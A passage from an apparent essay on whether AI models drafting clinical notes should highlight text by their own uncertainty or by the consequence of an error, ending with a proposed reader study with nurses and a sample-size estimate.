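| Restaurant's phone number | $20 | 11% |
| Adjective | $2 | Never |

Under this rule, an assistant marks a dose when the chance of error is above about one in 2,250. Hardly any assistant could show that its doses are more reliable than that, so in practice every dose is marked. Whether the booking and the phone number are marked depends on the model's confidence. People who disagree about whether to mark spans by doubt or by consequence are therefore partly thinking of different texts. Marking should probably depend on consequence for prescriptions and court deadlines, and on doubt for most everyday answers.

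In the formula, d stays at 0.9 however many marks there are. If readers get used to the marks and d falls to 0.1, the threshold for a dose rises only to 0.4%, so marking could still be worthwhile. But the reader would then miss nine in ten of the wrong doses, so a developer would do better to find a signal that people don't learn to ignore.

An assistant could use one signal for text that is important to check and another for text that may be wrong. For example, it could put the source passage beside every dose, which prompts a nurse to check the dose without suggesting that it is wrong, and leave a blank only where it couldn't establish the dose. If it marked both kinds of text in red, the nurse couldn't tell which doses were in doubt.

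### An experiment to decide between them

To settle the question, researchers would need to vary where the marks go and keep everything else the same. Nurses, pharmacists and doctors could review AI-drafted notes at their normal working speed, with the recording one click away. The notes would contain three kinds of known error: wrong doses, dates or negations that the model wrote with high confidence; similar errors that it wrote with low confidence; and errors in the surrounding text. Researchers would assign each reader to one of five groups.

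| Group | What has a colour mark |
|---|---|
| No marks | Nothing |
| Doubt | Any word with low confidence |
| Consequence | Every dose, date and negation |
| Both | Doses, dates and negations with low confidence |
| Random | As many doses, dates and negations as in "Both", chosen by chance |

The random group would show whether the marks work by pointing to errors or just by making people read more slowly. The researchers should count errors caught in marked and unmarked text separately, weight each error by the harm it could cause, and record how often readers change a correct value to a wrong one.

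Marking the spans where an error would matter most would be the best choice if readers given those marks caught many more of the assistant's confident errors and no fewer errors in the surrounding text. If nearly all the dangerous errors turned out to be low-confidence ones, readers given marks only on spans that were both high-consequence and low-confidence would catch almost as many in less time. Marking any word the assistant doubted would be best only if the surrounding text contained harmful errors that the other groups missed. If every kind of mark made readers miss more errors in the unmarked text than it helped them catch in the marked text, plain text with a source beside it would be safer.

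A study would need roughly 390 readings of planted errors in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught, for example 40 readers with ten errors each. In practice it would need more, because results from the same reader tend to be similar. The study should also run for several weeks, with errors as rare as they are in practice, since a mark that works at first may stop working later.
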